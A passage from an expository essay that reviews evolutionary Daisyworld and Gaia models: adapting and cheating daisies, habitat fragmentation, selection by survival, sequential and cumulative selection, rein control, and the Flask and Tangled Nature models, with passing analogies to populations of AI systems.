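Daisies that adapt within limits survive over more than twice the original range, but they steady the temperature much less. So the reply to Robertson and Robinson succeeds in principle, although the planet it rescues is only a modest regulator. (The low figure for mutating colour has a different cause. With many shades available, the winners are usually close to the colour of the soil, so changes in their cover have little effect.)

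Wood and colleagues also complain that Robertson and Robinson gave few details of how they implemented the model in their original challenge, which makes the model hard to reproduce. They object too that Robertson and Robinson let preferred temperature evolve but not colour, with no particular reason to favour one over the other.

### When both traits evolve

Williams and Noble allowed both kinds of evolution at once in *Evolution and the regulation of environmental variables* (2005). *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks* (Williams, 2006) describes the model more fully. The planet is a small grid of patches. Each patch is either bare or holds one kind of daisy, and each kind has its own colour and preferred temperature. The better daisies are growing, the more often they colonise neighbouring bare patches. Occasionally a completely new kind appears on a bare patch, which represents mutation. The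 temperature scale is arbitrary.

When the daisies could prefer any temperature from 70 to 130, they flourished but didn't regulate the temperature. Their preferences and the planet's temperature both followed the sun, except for short spells when one preference happened to dominate and the daisies' colours held the temperature there. Regulation returned when daisies had a lower maximum growth rate the further their preferred temperature was from 100. Williams also tried a world with only two possible preferences, 65 and 135. As the sun strengthened, the daisies held the temperature near 65 for a while and then near 135.

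Williams concluded from these runs that regulation requires both a need and an ability. Daisies have the ability if their colour can change the temperature. They have the need only if changing their surroundings gains them something they couldn't get more easily by changing themselves.

"More easily" can mean faster, as Williams and Noble found by varying how fast each trait mutated. Regulation failed when colour mutated much more slowly than preferred temperature, because the right shades didn't appear in time, but it returned when colour's relative mutation rate was high enough. When that rate was higher still, the planet went through a series of regulated periods, each at a different temperature, even though there was no limit on the temperatures the daisies could prefer.

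During each of these periods, nearly all the daisies preferred the same temperature, and their colours kept the planet at it. That temperature was a historical accident, but it persisted because mutants that preferred a different one grew badly in the climate the established daisies maintained. Each period ended when the sun became too strong for any available colour to offset. The population then collapsed, new kinds moved in, and another period began at a higher temperature.

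Wood, Ackland and Lenton (2006), in *Mutation of albedo and growth response produces oscillations in a spatial Daisyworld*, let both colour and preferred temperature evolve on a larger surface, where heat flows between neighbouring patches and the ground takes time to warm and cool. They limited the range of preferred temperatures, as Lenton and Lovelock had recommended, but the population, average colour and temperature still went through regular cycles, each lasting hundreds of daisy generations.

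The likely mechanism begins when cheats, such as dark daisies that prefer warmth, appear on a well-regulated, crowded planet. They heat their surroundings, which slows the growth of every daisy nearby but slows the cheats less. If the extra heat cuts an ordinary daisy's growth rate from 1 to 0.7 and a cheat's only to 0.8, the cheat's share of the ground still increases, because share depends on growing faster than the neighbours.

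As the cheats spread, the climate deteriorates and the population crashes. Patches that happen to contain no cheats are more likely to survive. Their daisies spread into the empty ground and restore the temperature, until crowding gives new cheats the advantage again. (Whether this counts as natural selection between whole patches belongs to the dispute in the next section.)

These dark daisies are far more harmful than Lovelock's grey ones. A grey daisy doesn't help regulate the temperature, so other daisies outcompete it as soon as the temperature is bad, but the dark, warmth-loving daisy creates conditions in which it grows better than its competitors. The model has a state in which every daisy grows as fast as possible, but this state is unstable because mutants that grow more slowly can invade by slowing their competitors even more.

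It is harder to say whether the planet regulates itself. The temperature stays within habitable limits and life persists over a range of luminosities, but the population repeatedly booms and crashes. At low mutation rates, daisies with different preferences can form separate regions that work against each other, and sometimes everything dies before the cycle starts. Wood and colleagues suspect that a more complex ecosystem would regulate better, but this is so far a guess. Slow heating and cooling of the ground also contribute to the cycle, so cheats may not fully explain it.

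A small unpublished experiment by Clark and Ackland, which Wood and colleagues mention, points to another danger. They added poppies that could evolve to eat daisies, though doing so reduced their own growth. If the reduction was large, the poppies died out. If it was small, they became plant-eaters, ate every daisy and then evolved back into ordinary plants, so someone who saw only the final state would find just harmless poppies.

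### Breaking up the habitat

Separate patches help Daisyworld recover from cheats, but too much separation stops regulation. Von Bloh, Block and Schellnhuber (1997), in *Self-stabilization of the biosphere under global change*, modelled a planet as a grid of cells where the daisies' colour mutates but their preferred temperature doesn't. A bare cell gets seeds only from neighbouring cells, and heat spreads across the surface. While the planet is intact, its average temperature settles at the optimum for daisies.

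Von Bloh, Block and Schellnhuber then made randomly chosen cells permanently barren, as a crude model of towns and roads spreading across a landscape. The temperature hardly changed until about 40% of the cells were barren. After that, regulation broke down progressively. Von Bloh, Block and colleagues (1999), in *Tutorial Modelling of geosphere–biosphere interactions*, put the threshold at 40.7% and found that it didn't depend on the strength of the sun or on the width of the grid, which ranged from 200 to 1,600 cells.

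On a large square grid, randomly chosen cells form a connected route from one side to the other only if they make up more than 59.3% of the total, so the living cells break up into islands once more than 40.7% are barren. When fewer are barren, the barren cells lose their heat to the daisies around them, and the best shades can spread across the planet. On separate islands, daisies compete only with their immediate neighbours, and chance can leave an island with the wrong colours and no way to get better ones.

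The amount of habitat matters less than its arrangement. When Von Bloh, Block and Schellnhuber removed the same area by shrinking the living region to a smaller and smaller square, the temperature rose from the start, almost in proportion to the loss. The remaining daisies were connected to one another, but most of the barren land was too far away for them to cool. Regulation therefore requires daisies to be close to the land they need to cool, as well as connected to one another. The threshold depends on the grid, and seeds that could jump over a barren cell would presumably raise it.

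Grazing animals made fragmentation more dangerous. In the 1999 study, grazers with a death rate below about 5% per time step turned even a slightly fragmented planet into a near-desert. Between 5% and 7%, a lower death rate led to fewer grazers on a moderately fragmented planet, because the grazers ate too many of the daisies that kept it cool.

### What regulation depends on

In most of these results, regulation lasts when two conditions are met. The first is that a bad temperature keeps hurting the daisies, because they can't adapt to it or can't adapt quickly enough. The second is that the trait that helps an individual daisy also corrects the temperature they all share. Robertson and Robinson's daisies didn't meet the first condition because they adapted. Kudzu didn't meet the second, because the warmth it produced helped it but made the shared climate worse.

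Two cases seem to break the rule. One is the version with clouds from the previous section, where the trait that helps a daisy in the cold makes the cold worse, yet the temperature holds steady below the optimum. Watson and Lovelock concluded that reversing a feedback can at worst eliminate the less well-adapted species.

Kudzu shows that this is too optimistic once growth curves can differ. In the cloudy version, every daisy has the same fixed curve, and its hump shape stops the cooling. So the temperature can hold steady without the link between private advantage and shared benefit, though not near the daisies' optimum. But this stability depends on the daisies being unable to adapt. If they could evolve, a black daisy that grew best in slightly cooler conditions would probably spread, bring more clouds and cool the planet further, until the cooling reached some physical limit.

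The other case is a model by Staley (2002), in *Darwinian Selection Leads to Gaia*, where daisies adapt to the temperature and still regulate it. Staley used one type of daisy, white, on a dark planet. The daisies compete for sunlight instead of ground, and only their preferred temperature $T_0$ evolves. If $x$ is the fraction of the planet they cover, then

$$\frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt} = cE\left[1 - \left(\frac{T - T_0}{w}\right)^2\right] - \gamma, \qquad E = SL\,(1 - A) = \sigma T^4.$$

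Here $E$ is the energy the planet absorbs, $c$ is how efficiently daisies turn it into growth, $w$ is the range of temperatures they tolerate on either side of $T_0$, and $\gamma$ is the death rate. Evolution brings $T_0$ to the actual temperature, which makes the bracket equal to 1. The population then stops changing when $cE = \gamma$, or

$$T = \left(\frac{\gamma}{c\,\sigma}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The sun's luminosity $L$ has dropped out. A brighter sun supports more daisies, which reflect more light until the absorbed energy is back at $\gamma/c$. With albedos of 0.25 for the ground and 0.75 for the daisies, this can continue while the sun triples in strength. (Wood and colleagues note that the planet must start within certain bounds and have time to settle.)

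The daisies in this model can adapt to any temperature but not to too little light. Their fixed need is now for energy rather than warmth, and that is enough for regulation. The rule therefore needs a small correction to allow members to adapt to some features of their environment, as long as they keep at least one need that they can't evolve away and meeting that need restores the shared variable.

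The temperature on Staley's planet is also ideal for its daisies only because they have adapted to it. It depends on how much light a daisy needs to replace itself, not on the temperature at which daisies grow best. If that need could evolve too, a mutant that needed less light would spread while the others only replaced themselves. As it spread, it would reflect more sunlight and cool the planet, and its descendants would adapt to the cold.

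## Whether selection can act on a whole system

In nearly all the Daisyworld models, natural selection acts only on daisies, so it takes some luck for the planet to stay near the temperature at which they grow best. Animals don't rely on such luck, because natural selection acts on whole animals and favours those whose cells work together to keep the body warm. If something similar could act on a whole planet, or on a whole population of AI systems, regulation would have a more dependable cause than luck.

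### The objection

Doolittle argued in a 1981 essay, *Is Nature Really Motherly?*, that nothing like this could happen to a planet, and Dawkins made the same case in three pages of *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- If life regulates the planet for life's benefit, the regulation is an adaptation, and adaptations come from natural selection.
- Natural selection needs a population of rivals that differ from one another.
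- The rivals must reproduce and pass on their differences.
- There is only one biosphere (all living things on Earth taken together), and it has no offspring.
- The biosphere's regulation therefore can't be an adaptation.

Doolittle (2019), in *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*, quotes Dawkins on what selection among whole planets would require. The universe would have to be full of dead planets whose regulation had failed, with a few well-regulated ones among them. The successful planets would also have to seed new planets with copies of their life.

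Life could still steady the climate as a by-product, an effect that natural selection did not favour. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, give the example of earthworms. Worms burrow because burrowing helps them. As a by-product, it lets air into the soil, which leads to a greater variety of plants. A by-product can be useful and last a long time, but if worms evolved to burrow less, natural selection would do nothing to restore the plants.

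### Survival without reproduction

Doolittle has since changed his mind and now rejects the premise that rivals must reproduce. Some living things last by growing and replacing their parts. Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah that covers more than 100 acres, is a single clone whose roots have been sending up new trunks for tens of thousands of years. In 2014 Doolittle proposed that natural selection could work on survival alone. In this selection by survival, features that help things last build up in a group because the things without them disappear.

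For example, suppose there are 1,000 separate systems that never reproduce or interact, and only one in ten is stable at the start. In each period, a fragile system has a 50% chance of failing and a stable one has a 10% chance.

| Periods elapsed | Fragile systems left | Stable systems left | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 5 | 28 | 59 | 68% |
| 10 | 1 | 35 | 98% |

The group has become far more stable only because the fragile systems have gone; no system in it has changed. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, call selection by survival "(almost) a tautological observation", and they are right about this version, since survivors have whatever it took to survive.

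Doolittle's model is less trivial, because its systems can acquire new features at random, much as organisms acquire mutations. Suppose a fragile system lasts two periods on average and a stable one lasts ten. All 1,000 systems start out fragile, and each fragile system that survives a period has a 5% chance of becoming stable. After ten periods about 21 systems remain, and nearly all of them are stable. Features can also accumulate, because a stable system has five times as long as a fragile one to acquire another stabilising feature.

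None of this improves the odds for a system chosen in advance. A fragile system in this example has less than a one in twenty chance of ever becoming stable, because it will probably fail first. Its chance is the same whether it is alone or one of 1,000. Lenton (2025) makes the general point in *The evolution of Gaia(s)* that differential survival filters a group without giving any member a tendency to acquire stabilising features. That tendency has to come from a process inside the system.

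Doolittle also answers the premise about rivals. All life today descends from one ancestor, but that ancestor probably had contemporaries whose descendants died out. Each ancestor and its descendants form a clade. A clade can't reproduce, because any new descendant belongs to the same clade, so it can only persist or go extinct. On this view, the Earth's present life is the clade that outlasted its rivals, perhaps partly because its members recycled one another's waste.

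Hermida and Okasha accept that selection by survival can work among many clades, but any rivals of our own clade must have died out very early. Most of the features the Gaia hypothesis is meant to explain appeared much later, when our clade had no rivals left. Clades within it still compete, but this competition can't explain an adaptation of the whole.

### What survivors can infer

People could only have arisen on a planet that stayed habitable for long enough. The Earth's long record of habitability is therefore subject to observer bias, because any observers would find such a record on their own planet, whatever had caused it.

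Suppose that observers take ten periods to evolve and that all 1,000 systems are fragile and can never become stable. About one of them will last ten periods by luck alone. Its inhabitants will see that their system has always survived and may well conclude that something has been protecting it. They would be wrong, and their next period would be as dangerous as any other.

The bias can also create an appearance of progress. Lenton, Daines and colleagues (2018) point out in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* that large brains need a lot of oxygen, so observers were bound to find that oxygen had risen in their past. Biospheres in general may show no such trend.

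Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, still thinks luck is a poor explanation, because adding more planets helps surprisingly little. Suppose regulation requires several independent features, each with a one in ten chance of appearing. Among a trillion planets, roughly Arthur's estimate of the number of stars in the Milky Way, about one would have twelve of these features. Among a thousand times as many planets, about one would have fifteen.

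This is a good argument against luck if regulation needs many features at once and the supply of planets is limited. But nobody knows how many features it needs, or how many different combinations would work. Observers will also only find themselves on habitable planets, however rare those are.

Other planets would make better evidence, since our existence doesn't depend on what happened there. Stars brighten with age, so the zone around a star where water stays liquid moves slowly outwards. If biospheres usually die young, Lenton expects astronomers to find living ones spread evenly across that zone. If biospheres tend to stabilise themselves, there should be more of them near its inner edge, and perhaps some closer in, where a lifeless planet would already be too hot. (Life that was generally slow to start would also shift the pattern towards the inner edge, though not past it.)

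### Repeated trials of one system

Lenton and colleagues propose that selection can act on repeated attempts by the same system instead of on many rivals, which they call sequential selection. Life appears and begins to change its surroundings. If the changes help it grow, growth continues until conditions pass the optimum and further change becomes harmful. This negative feedback may settle the system into an attractor. If the changes are harmful but the harm arrives too late to slow growth, the planet may approach the limits of habitability. For instance, it might freeze almost completely, with life surviving around hot springs. When conditions improve, the survivors spread again and a new arrangement forms. This repeats until a stable arrangement forms and persists.

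The idea goes back to Ashby's homeostat, a machine from the 1940s that rewired itself at random until it became stable. This process needs no rivals or offspring, but it achieves less than natural selection. Lenton and colleagues describe it as "satisficing rather than optimising", meaning the system stops at the first stable arrangement and doesn't refine it.

Everything depends on surviving the failures. Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, note that the theory makes the debatable assumption that no collapse is final. Suppose each new arrangement has a 10% chance of being stable, and each collapse kills everything with probability $d$. The chance of reaching a stable arrangement before dying is then

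$$P = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,d}.$$

If collapses are never fatal, the system is certain to find stability eventually. The chance falls to 92% if 1% of collapses are fatal, 53% if 10% are, and 18% if 50% are. Sequential selection can therefore explain how a robust system finds stability, but not why the system was robust enough to survive its earlier collapses.

The outcome also depends on what carries over from one attempt to the next. Lenton concedes that if each collapse wipes out everything, later stable states will be no better on average than earlier ones. But if some species survive, for example in refuges, each attempt starts with more to work with. Lenton compares this to a gas molecule wandering at random through connected boxes of increasing size. Even if it starts in the smallest box, it is most likely to end up in the largest, because that box has the most room. A biosphere should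 likewise drift towards overall conditions that many different combinations of organisms can produce, and Lenton expects these to be the more diverse, productive and stable ones. The argument could fail at that last step, because the analogy doesn't guarantee that conditions many combinations can produce are also stable.

Hermida and Okasha argue that sequential selection is not selection in Darwin's sense, using an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. If every child in a class is good at music, the reason may be that each had years of training, or that the school admitted only children who passed a music exam. Training explains why these particular children are musical, while the exam explains why the class contains musical children instead of others, but not how any of them learned to play. Darwinian explanations work like the exam, whereas sequential selection works like the training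 because it explains how a single biosphere changed.

Hermida and Okasha don't think this makes sequential selection false or useless. They argue, more damagingly, that with only one biosphere, we can't tell whether it survived because of a stabilising feature it acquired or by chance. With a large population, we could compare biospheres that have the feature with those that don't. A single surviving biosphere is like a single coin toss that lands heads, which can't show whether the coin was biased.

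Models, other planets, and experiments on systems that can be run more than once might help with this. A population of software agents is easier to test than the Earth, since an experimenter can restart the population a thousand times with and without the feature.

### Selection among the parts

If selection can't act on the one biosphere, it might still act on the ecosystems or organisms inside it. Bourrat (2023), in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, uses an equation by the geneticist George Price to show that the same change can look quite different depending on the level at which one describes it. In its usual form the Price equation is

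$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, z) + \mathrm{E}(\omega\,\Delta z).$$

Here $z$ is some trait, $\bar z$ is its average over a group, and $\omega$ is how much each member grows relative to the average member. The covariance term is the part of the change in $\bar z$ due to selection, and it is positive when members with more of the trait grow more. The other term is the part due to changes in the members themselves. If the average height in a school rises, either taller pupils have been joining and shorter ones leaving, or the pupils have grown.

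A group with one member has no variation, so its covariance is zero. Describe the Earth as a single thing, and selection explains none of its history. But now divide a planet into four equal ecosystems, one white with an albedo of 1 and three black with an albedo of 0. The average is 0.25. The white ecosystem doubles in size ($\omega = 2$), taking over the ground of a black one that dies ($\omega = 0$), while the other two stay as they are ($\omega = 1$). The average albedo is now 0.5. No ecosystem has changed colour, so the whole increase comes from the covariance:

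$$\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, z) = \mathrm{E}(\omega z) - \mathrm{E}(\omega)\,\mathrm{E}(z) = 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25.$$

This was both a change within one individual, the planet, and selection among its ecosystems. Bourrat concludes that a planet can have adaptations without competing against other planets.

But the equation fits any change, including a disastrous one, such as when selection among plants led kudzu to take over Daisyworld and overheat it. Bourrat accepts that the equation alone can't explain why the whole system lasts, or what stops cheats from ruining it. Dawkins had already considered selection among the biosphere's parts and rejected it for this reason.

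Bourrat responds to the problem of cheats by arguing that damage often stays local. A patch full of cheats collapses, and healthier neighbours move in. A cheat could destroy everything only if it invaded every habitat before the patches it had already exploited collapsed. This argument is plausible for soil or shade, but not for gases that mix through the whole atmosphere or for damage that takes centuries to appear. In those cases, cheats and non-cheats suffer alike, and Bourrat relies instead on sequential selection.

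In the previous section, Daisyworld could recover from its dark, warmth-loving cheats because the damage they did was local, so patches without cheats outlasted the rest. Whether this was selection between patches depends on a distinction that Hermida and Okasha illustrate with squirrels. If grey squirrels are better foragers than red ones, the red species may die out, but only because individual grey squirrels outcompete individual red ones. The extinction is a side effect of that competition. Selection acts on groups only if something other than competition between individuals explains why groups with a certain trait last longer. By this test, there was selection between patches in Daisyworld, because the patches without cheats lasted longer even though competition between individual daisies favoured the cheats.

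### Chemical cycles as rivals

Chemical cycles may compete too. Nitrogen, for example, passes from the air into living things and back, and the cycle continues even as different microbes take over its steps. Doolittle and others sum this up as "it's the song, not the singer". If several versions of a cycle can exist, perhaps some outlast others.

Boyle and colleagues simulated this with an imaginary nutrient that exists in three forms. Each of four species, A to D, can convert one form into another, but only some members of each species do so. Together the species can recycle the nutrient by two routes, one using A and B and the other using C, D and B.

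The routes are rivals because of a side effect. The by-products of A and B react with a chemical reservoir, and the climate stays unchanged until the reservoir runs out. It then shifts abruptly, which stunts species C and breaks the longer route. Boyle and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of settings. When the side effect was strong, the A–B route generally displaced the longer one. Within each of the four species, natural selection had equally favoured the members that carried out reactions, so no advantage at that level explains which route won.

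The takeover didn't benefit life as a whole. Recycling was highest when the routes had no effect on the climate, and it fell once one route had eliminated the other. Boyle and colleagues call this a form of "tragedy of the commons". The takeover also depended on how slowly the climate changed. In one pair of runs, it happened when the climate changed ten times more slowly than the organisms did, but not when the climate changed twenty times more slowly.

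So whole patterns of interaction can compete without reproducing, at least in a model. The model doesn't show how often this happens, because the modellers decided that the side effect would harm C and spare A and B. Boyle and colleagues separately calculated the chance that all the necessary events would occur together, and their best guess was about one in twenty. They expect such contests only in rare upheavals, like the one more than two billion years ago when oxygen from photosynthesis made most of the planet uninhabitable for many older microbes.

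### Whether it needs to be Darwinian

Arthur and Wilkinson reject the argument's starting point because they see no reason why regulation has to be an adaptation or come from natural selection. Regulation has to be compatible with Darwinism, but it doesn't have to be predicted from it, just as weather is compatible with quantum mechanics but isn't predicted from it. They think the useful question is whether feedbacks between life and its environment produce stability, and that simulations are a better way to answer it than widening the definition of natural selection.

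Meynell and Lopez (2025), in *Gaia*, argue that the Earth can be an organism without being the kind of thing that evolves by natural selection, and that Doolittle and Dawkins were therefore attacking the wrong claim.

Arthur and Wilkinson defend the Gaia hypothesis, while Hermida and Okasha conclude that the traditional critique of it was "basically correct". But both pairs accept that living things can help to keep a planet habitable, and that this didn't result from natural selection on the planet as a whole. Arthur and Wilkinson's position seems more useful for understanding regulation without designed goals, because a population of programs can be stable whether or not anyone calls it adapted. However, stability that comes from feedback alone may not benefit the system that has it, whereas an adaptation by definition exists because it benefited its owner. Someone therefore has to check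 in each case whom the stability benefits.

### Cumulative selection

Arthur has since proposed a broader category that includes natural selection and some of its substitutes. A system undergoes cumulative selection if it meets three conditions:

- **Variation:** its features change at random over time.
- **Differential persistence:** some of its states last longer than others.
- **Memory:** a new state lasts about as long as the states just before it, because each change keeps most of what was there.

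Changes that make the system less persistent are soon replaced, while those that make it more persistent last longer, and later changes build on them. The system therefore spends more and more of its time in lasting states, even if it is the only one of its kind.

Memory makes this search far faster. Arthur adapts an example from Dawkins, using a combination lock with 23 wheels that each show one of 26 letters. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take around $10^{25}$ years to hit the right phrase. If each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, a single lock that never reproduces can reach the phrase in about ten minutes, even if the letters have to come right one at a time and in order.

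Every correct letter in the lock stays in place, which may not be true of a real system's partial improvements. For a planet or a market to keep them, each one must make the system last longer by itself. If five feedbacks stabilise a system only when all five are present, the first four bring no benefit, and all five have to arise together by chance. A wrong change can also destroy a biosphere and end the search, which cannot happen with the lock.

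Of the earlier proposals, plain selection by survival doesn't meet Arthur's conditions, because it only removes members from a fixed group and generates nothing new. Sequential selection meets them as long as something carries over after a collapse. Daisyworld's albedo also meets them, because on a hot planet a dark surface soon gives way to a paler one, though Arthur admits that this adds little to the usual explanation.

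Arthur's last example is the training of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. The network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, $s$. A loss function $L$ measures how far its answers are from the desired ones, and training repeatedly applies the rule

$$s \to s - \eta\,\nabla L.$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the numbers a small step the other way. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step uses a random selection of the training data, which provides the variation. The gradient tends to be steep where the loss is high, so the numbers change quickly there. They barely move near a good solution, so good states last longer. Because each step is small, the numbers stay close to their previous values, which provides the memory.

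The variation isn't purely random, because the gradient steers it towards lower loss. Arthur thinks it does little harm to include such cases and compares them to selective breeding. But the difference matters for self-regulation without designed goals. A neural network is a single system that can adapt without rivals or offspring, but it adapts to a loss function that somebody chose. An AI population with no controller has no overall loss function. It might still meet Arthur's three conditions, but selection would then favour any arrangement that lasts, which could include a price-fixing cartel.

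## Ecosystems whose feedbacks were not chosen in advance

Watson and Lovelock gave each colour of daisy the effect that would correct the temperature. Later modellers assigned effects at random, so an organism was as likely to make its surroundings worse as better. The test is how often the system still settles down. Living bacteria provide another check, because no modeller decided how they affect their surroundings.

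### A machine that rewired itself

In the late 1940s, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat from four wartime bomb navigation devices to explain how a nervous system might regulate itself. As Lenton and colleagues describe it, the machine controlled four variables, each with preset limits. Whenever a variable left its limits, the machine rewired its connections at random until the wiring kept all four variables within their limits. A strong enough outside disturbance could start the rewiring again.

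Ashby chose none of the homeostat's feedbacks, but he gave it a goal by choosing its limits and the rule for rewiring it. An ecosystem has no such rule. In sequential selection, extinction plays a similar role because a species' effects end when it dies out.

The search takes longer when the machine has more units. Suppose each unit has an even chance of being stable after a random rewiring, and all the units must be stable at once. Four units would need 16 attempts on average, and twenty would need about a million. Ashby's machine could keep trying because a failed attempt did it no harm.

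### A hundred random influences

Dyke and Weaver (2013), in *The Emergence of Environmental Homeostasis in Complex Ecosystems*, removed the preset rule too. Their model has one environmental variable $E$, which could be temperature, and 100 components, which could be species. Each component does best at some value $m_j$, drawn at random between 0 and 100. Its abundance is

$$a_j(E) = \exp\left(-\frac{(E - m_j)^2}{2w^2}\right),$$

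a bell-shaped curve whose width $w$ is 5. Each component also pushes $E$ up or down with a random strength $c_j$. With an outside push $P$ and suitable units of time, the variable changes as

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = P + F(E), \qquad F(E) = \sum_j c_j\,a_j(E).$$

Nothing in the model links the conditions a component prefers to the direction in which it pushes. To see why $E$ still holds steady, take just two components of equal strength, one that prefers 45 and one that prefers 55. Leave out the outside push and start $E$ near 50. There are four equally likely cases:

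| Component that prefers 45 | Component that prefers 55 | What happens to $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| raises $E$ | lowers $E$ | returns to 50 |
| lowers $E$ | raises $E$ | moves away from 50 |
| raises $E$ | raises $E$ | rises out of both ranges |
| lowers $E$ | lowers $E$ | falls out of both ranges |

In the top row, a rise in $E$ favours the component that lowers $E$ and weakens the one that raises it, so the rise reverses. This is called rein control, and a random pair has a one in four chance of showing it.

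Neither component in the stable pair improves conditions for itself. At 50, the one that prefers 45 is already too warm, and it pushes $E$ even higher. Black daisies in Daisyworld likewise warm patches that are already 5 K too hot for them. So this kind of regulation doesn't need a trait that benefits its owner.

With 100 components, $F$ is a wavy curve that crosses zero in several places. Where it crosses from positive to negative, the net push is upwards below the crossing and downwards above it, so $E$ stays there. Where it crosses from negative to positive, $E$ moves away. The two kinds of crossing alternate along the curve, so stabilising arrangements are no more common than destabilising ones. But $E$ can't rest at an unstable crossing, so it keeps moving until it reaches a stable one, provided there is one in that direction. In the model, negative feedback therefore prevails even though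 positive feedback is just as likely.

Once there are enough components, the expected number of stable values depends only on the ratio of the whole range $R$ to the width $w$. With one variable and no outside push, it works out at about

$$\frac{R}{2\sqrt{2}\,\pi\,w} = \frac{100}{8.9 \times 5} \approx 2.3.$$

Adding more species beyond that point does not change the system's stability. Dyke and Weaver also replaced the bell curve with lopsided and two-peaked curves and got much the same behaviour.

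The stable pair also shows why regulation fails suddenly. Suppose each component pushes with a force of 1 at full abundance. An outside push of 0.5 moves $E$ only from 50 to 52.2, where the pair pushes back with equal force. A push of 0.89 moves $E$ to 56, where the pair is pushing back as hard as it can. If the push is slightly stronger, $E$ keeps moving until it reaches a value where other components can balance the push. In the simulation with 100 components, $E$ stayed nearly constant at one value after another as the outside push grew, with abrupt jumps in between. The last jump reversed only after the push had fallen far below the level that caused it, an effect called hysteresis.

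Most real systems have more than one shared variable. When Dyke and Weaver let every component respond to several variables and affect them all, the number of stable states grew exponentially with the number of variables. However, the chance that a system with a random start would stay between 0 and 100 while it settled fell roughly linearly. This is partly because several variables together can spiral or swing widely before settling, and the system fails if even one of them leaves the range.

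Dyke and Weaver acknowledge two large simplifications. The components can't evolve, and they respond much faster than the environment changes. The assumption that a component's abundance depends only on current conditions seems to me at least as important to the result. It means a vanished species reappears as soon as conditions suit it, as if the system had a seed store that never ran out.

### Evolving microbes and the rebels among them

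Hywel Williams and Timothy Lenton published the Flask model, in which the organisms evolve, in 2007. Nutrients flow steadily into a simulated flask of fluid, and fluid flows out. The flask starts with identical microbes, whose genes determine what they eat, what they excrete, how their by-products change conditions such as temperature, and which conditions suit them. A gene that helps a microbe feed can come with any effect on the temperature, good or bad. Lenton and colleagues summarise the model and its later variants.

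Nutrient recycling emerged reliably. One microbe's waste is food that no other microbe is eating, so a mutant that can live on it does well. Once the waste of the last microbe in a chain feeds the first, all the microbes in the chain grow faster because they no longer depend only on the inflow of nutrients. Ordinary natural selection is enough to explain this, since each step benefits the microbe that takes it.

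Temperature regulation was less reliable. When microbes could adapt to any conditions, "rebels" sometimes appeared. A rebel grows quickly on an under-used nutrient and, as a side effect, shifts the temperature away from what the other microbes have adapted to. The population then crashed and usually recovered, but in extreme cases everything died. A rebel benefits from the nutrient but not from the damage, unlike the dark daisies, which benefited from overheating their neighbours.

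When all the microbes shared one fixed temperature preference, they did regulate the temperature, but to one side of their optimum, like the daisies in the cloudy version of Daisyworld. The temperature is stable above the optimum if the microbes' combined effect is to heat the flask, and below it if they cool the flask. A mutant that only strengthens or weakens this effect changes the size of the population, but one that reverses it can move the temperature to the other side of the optimum.

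Williams and Lenton later connected several flasks, with some mixing between neighbours. Communities that improved their own conditions became denser and spread into flasks where communities had made conditions worse. Lenton notes that after an abrupt disturbance, the average effect of life tended to oppose the change. This works only where the damage stays local, as with the patches of cheats on Daisyworld.

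In *ExoGaia*, another model with randomly mutating life, only some simulated planets stay habitable. *Robustness of Gaian Feedbacks to Climate Perturbations* (2019) subjected these planets to rapid cooling, rapid warming and gradual warming. Life survived larger changes when they came gradually, and it was most likely to survive on planets where regulation also emerged when the climate was not disturbed.

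### A reserve of rare species

The Tangled Nature model simulates species that evolve in response to one another. *An Entropic Model of Gaia* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2017) extends it so that species also change the carrying capacity, the number of individuals the environment can support.

Each individual has a genome of 20 zeros and ones, which allows about a million species. The program draws the effect of each species on every other at random, with help and harm equally likely, and sets three quarters of the direct effects to zero. It then repeats two steps. First, it picks a random individual, which may reproduce. If it does, each digit has a 1% chance of being copied incorrectly. Then the program picks another individual and kills it with a probability of 20%.

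The chance of reproducing rises with fitness. In the version that Arthur and Nicholson used later, the fitness of species $i$ is

$$f_i = \sum_j J_{ij}\,\frac{N_j}{N} - \sum_j K_{ij} N_j - \mu N - \nu N^2.$$

$N_j$ is the number of individuals of species $j$, and $N$ is the total. $J_{ij}$ is the direct effect of species $j$ on species $i$, and $K_{ij}$ is the harm that $j$ does to $i$'s environment (a negative value is an improvement). The last two terms are the penalty for crowding, with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.000005$.

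A few common species that help one another soon make up most of the population. Arthur and Nicholson call them the core, and the many rare species around them the cloud. This arrangement can last a long time before a "quake" ends it, typically when a mutant that benefits from the core appears and multiplies. The extra crowding makes the core species decline, and the mutant, which depended on them, declines too. A new core then forms from the remaining species, usually the combination that grows fastest.

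Arthur and Nicholson ran the model 1,000 times for 200,000 generations. On average, the population grew, quakes became less frequent, and life raised the carrying capacity. These averages exclude the roughly 1% of runs in which two species improved each other's environment so strongly that the population grew without limit.

Quakes become rarer because a crowded world is harder to invade. A species spreads only if its chance of reproducing exceeds the 20% death rate, which requires a fitness above −1.39. With the values above, a newcomer needs about 50 units of help from the other species to overcome the crowding in a population of 500, and about 104 in a population of 1,000.

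In *Selection Principles for Gaia*, Arthur and Nicholson (2019) then examined the effect of diversity. They switched off mutation and started 1,000 populations with 500 individuals each, divided among a chosen number of species. Chance fluctuations wiped out many of the smaller populations, most of them within a few thousand generations. In another experiment, they replaced each extinct population with a new random one, and replacements became rarer over time. In both experiments, populations that started with more species ended up larger.

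With mutation on, most of the 1,000 populations survived to the end, even though each had started from a single species. Mutation keeps refilling the cloud, which supplies the next core after a quake. Larger populations have larger clouds, so each recovery tends to have more combinations to draw on than the one before. Arthur and Nicholson suggest that dormant microbes, sheltered habitats and gene exchange between bacteria provide a similar reserve on Earth. By the same reasoning, an AI population of copies of one model would have little to rebuild from after a collapse.

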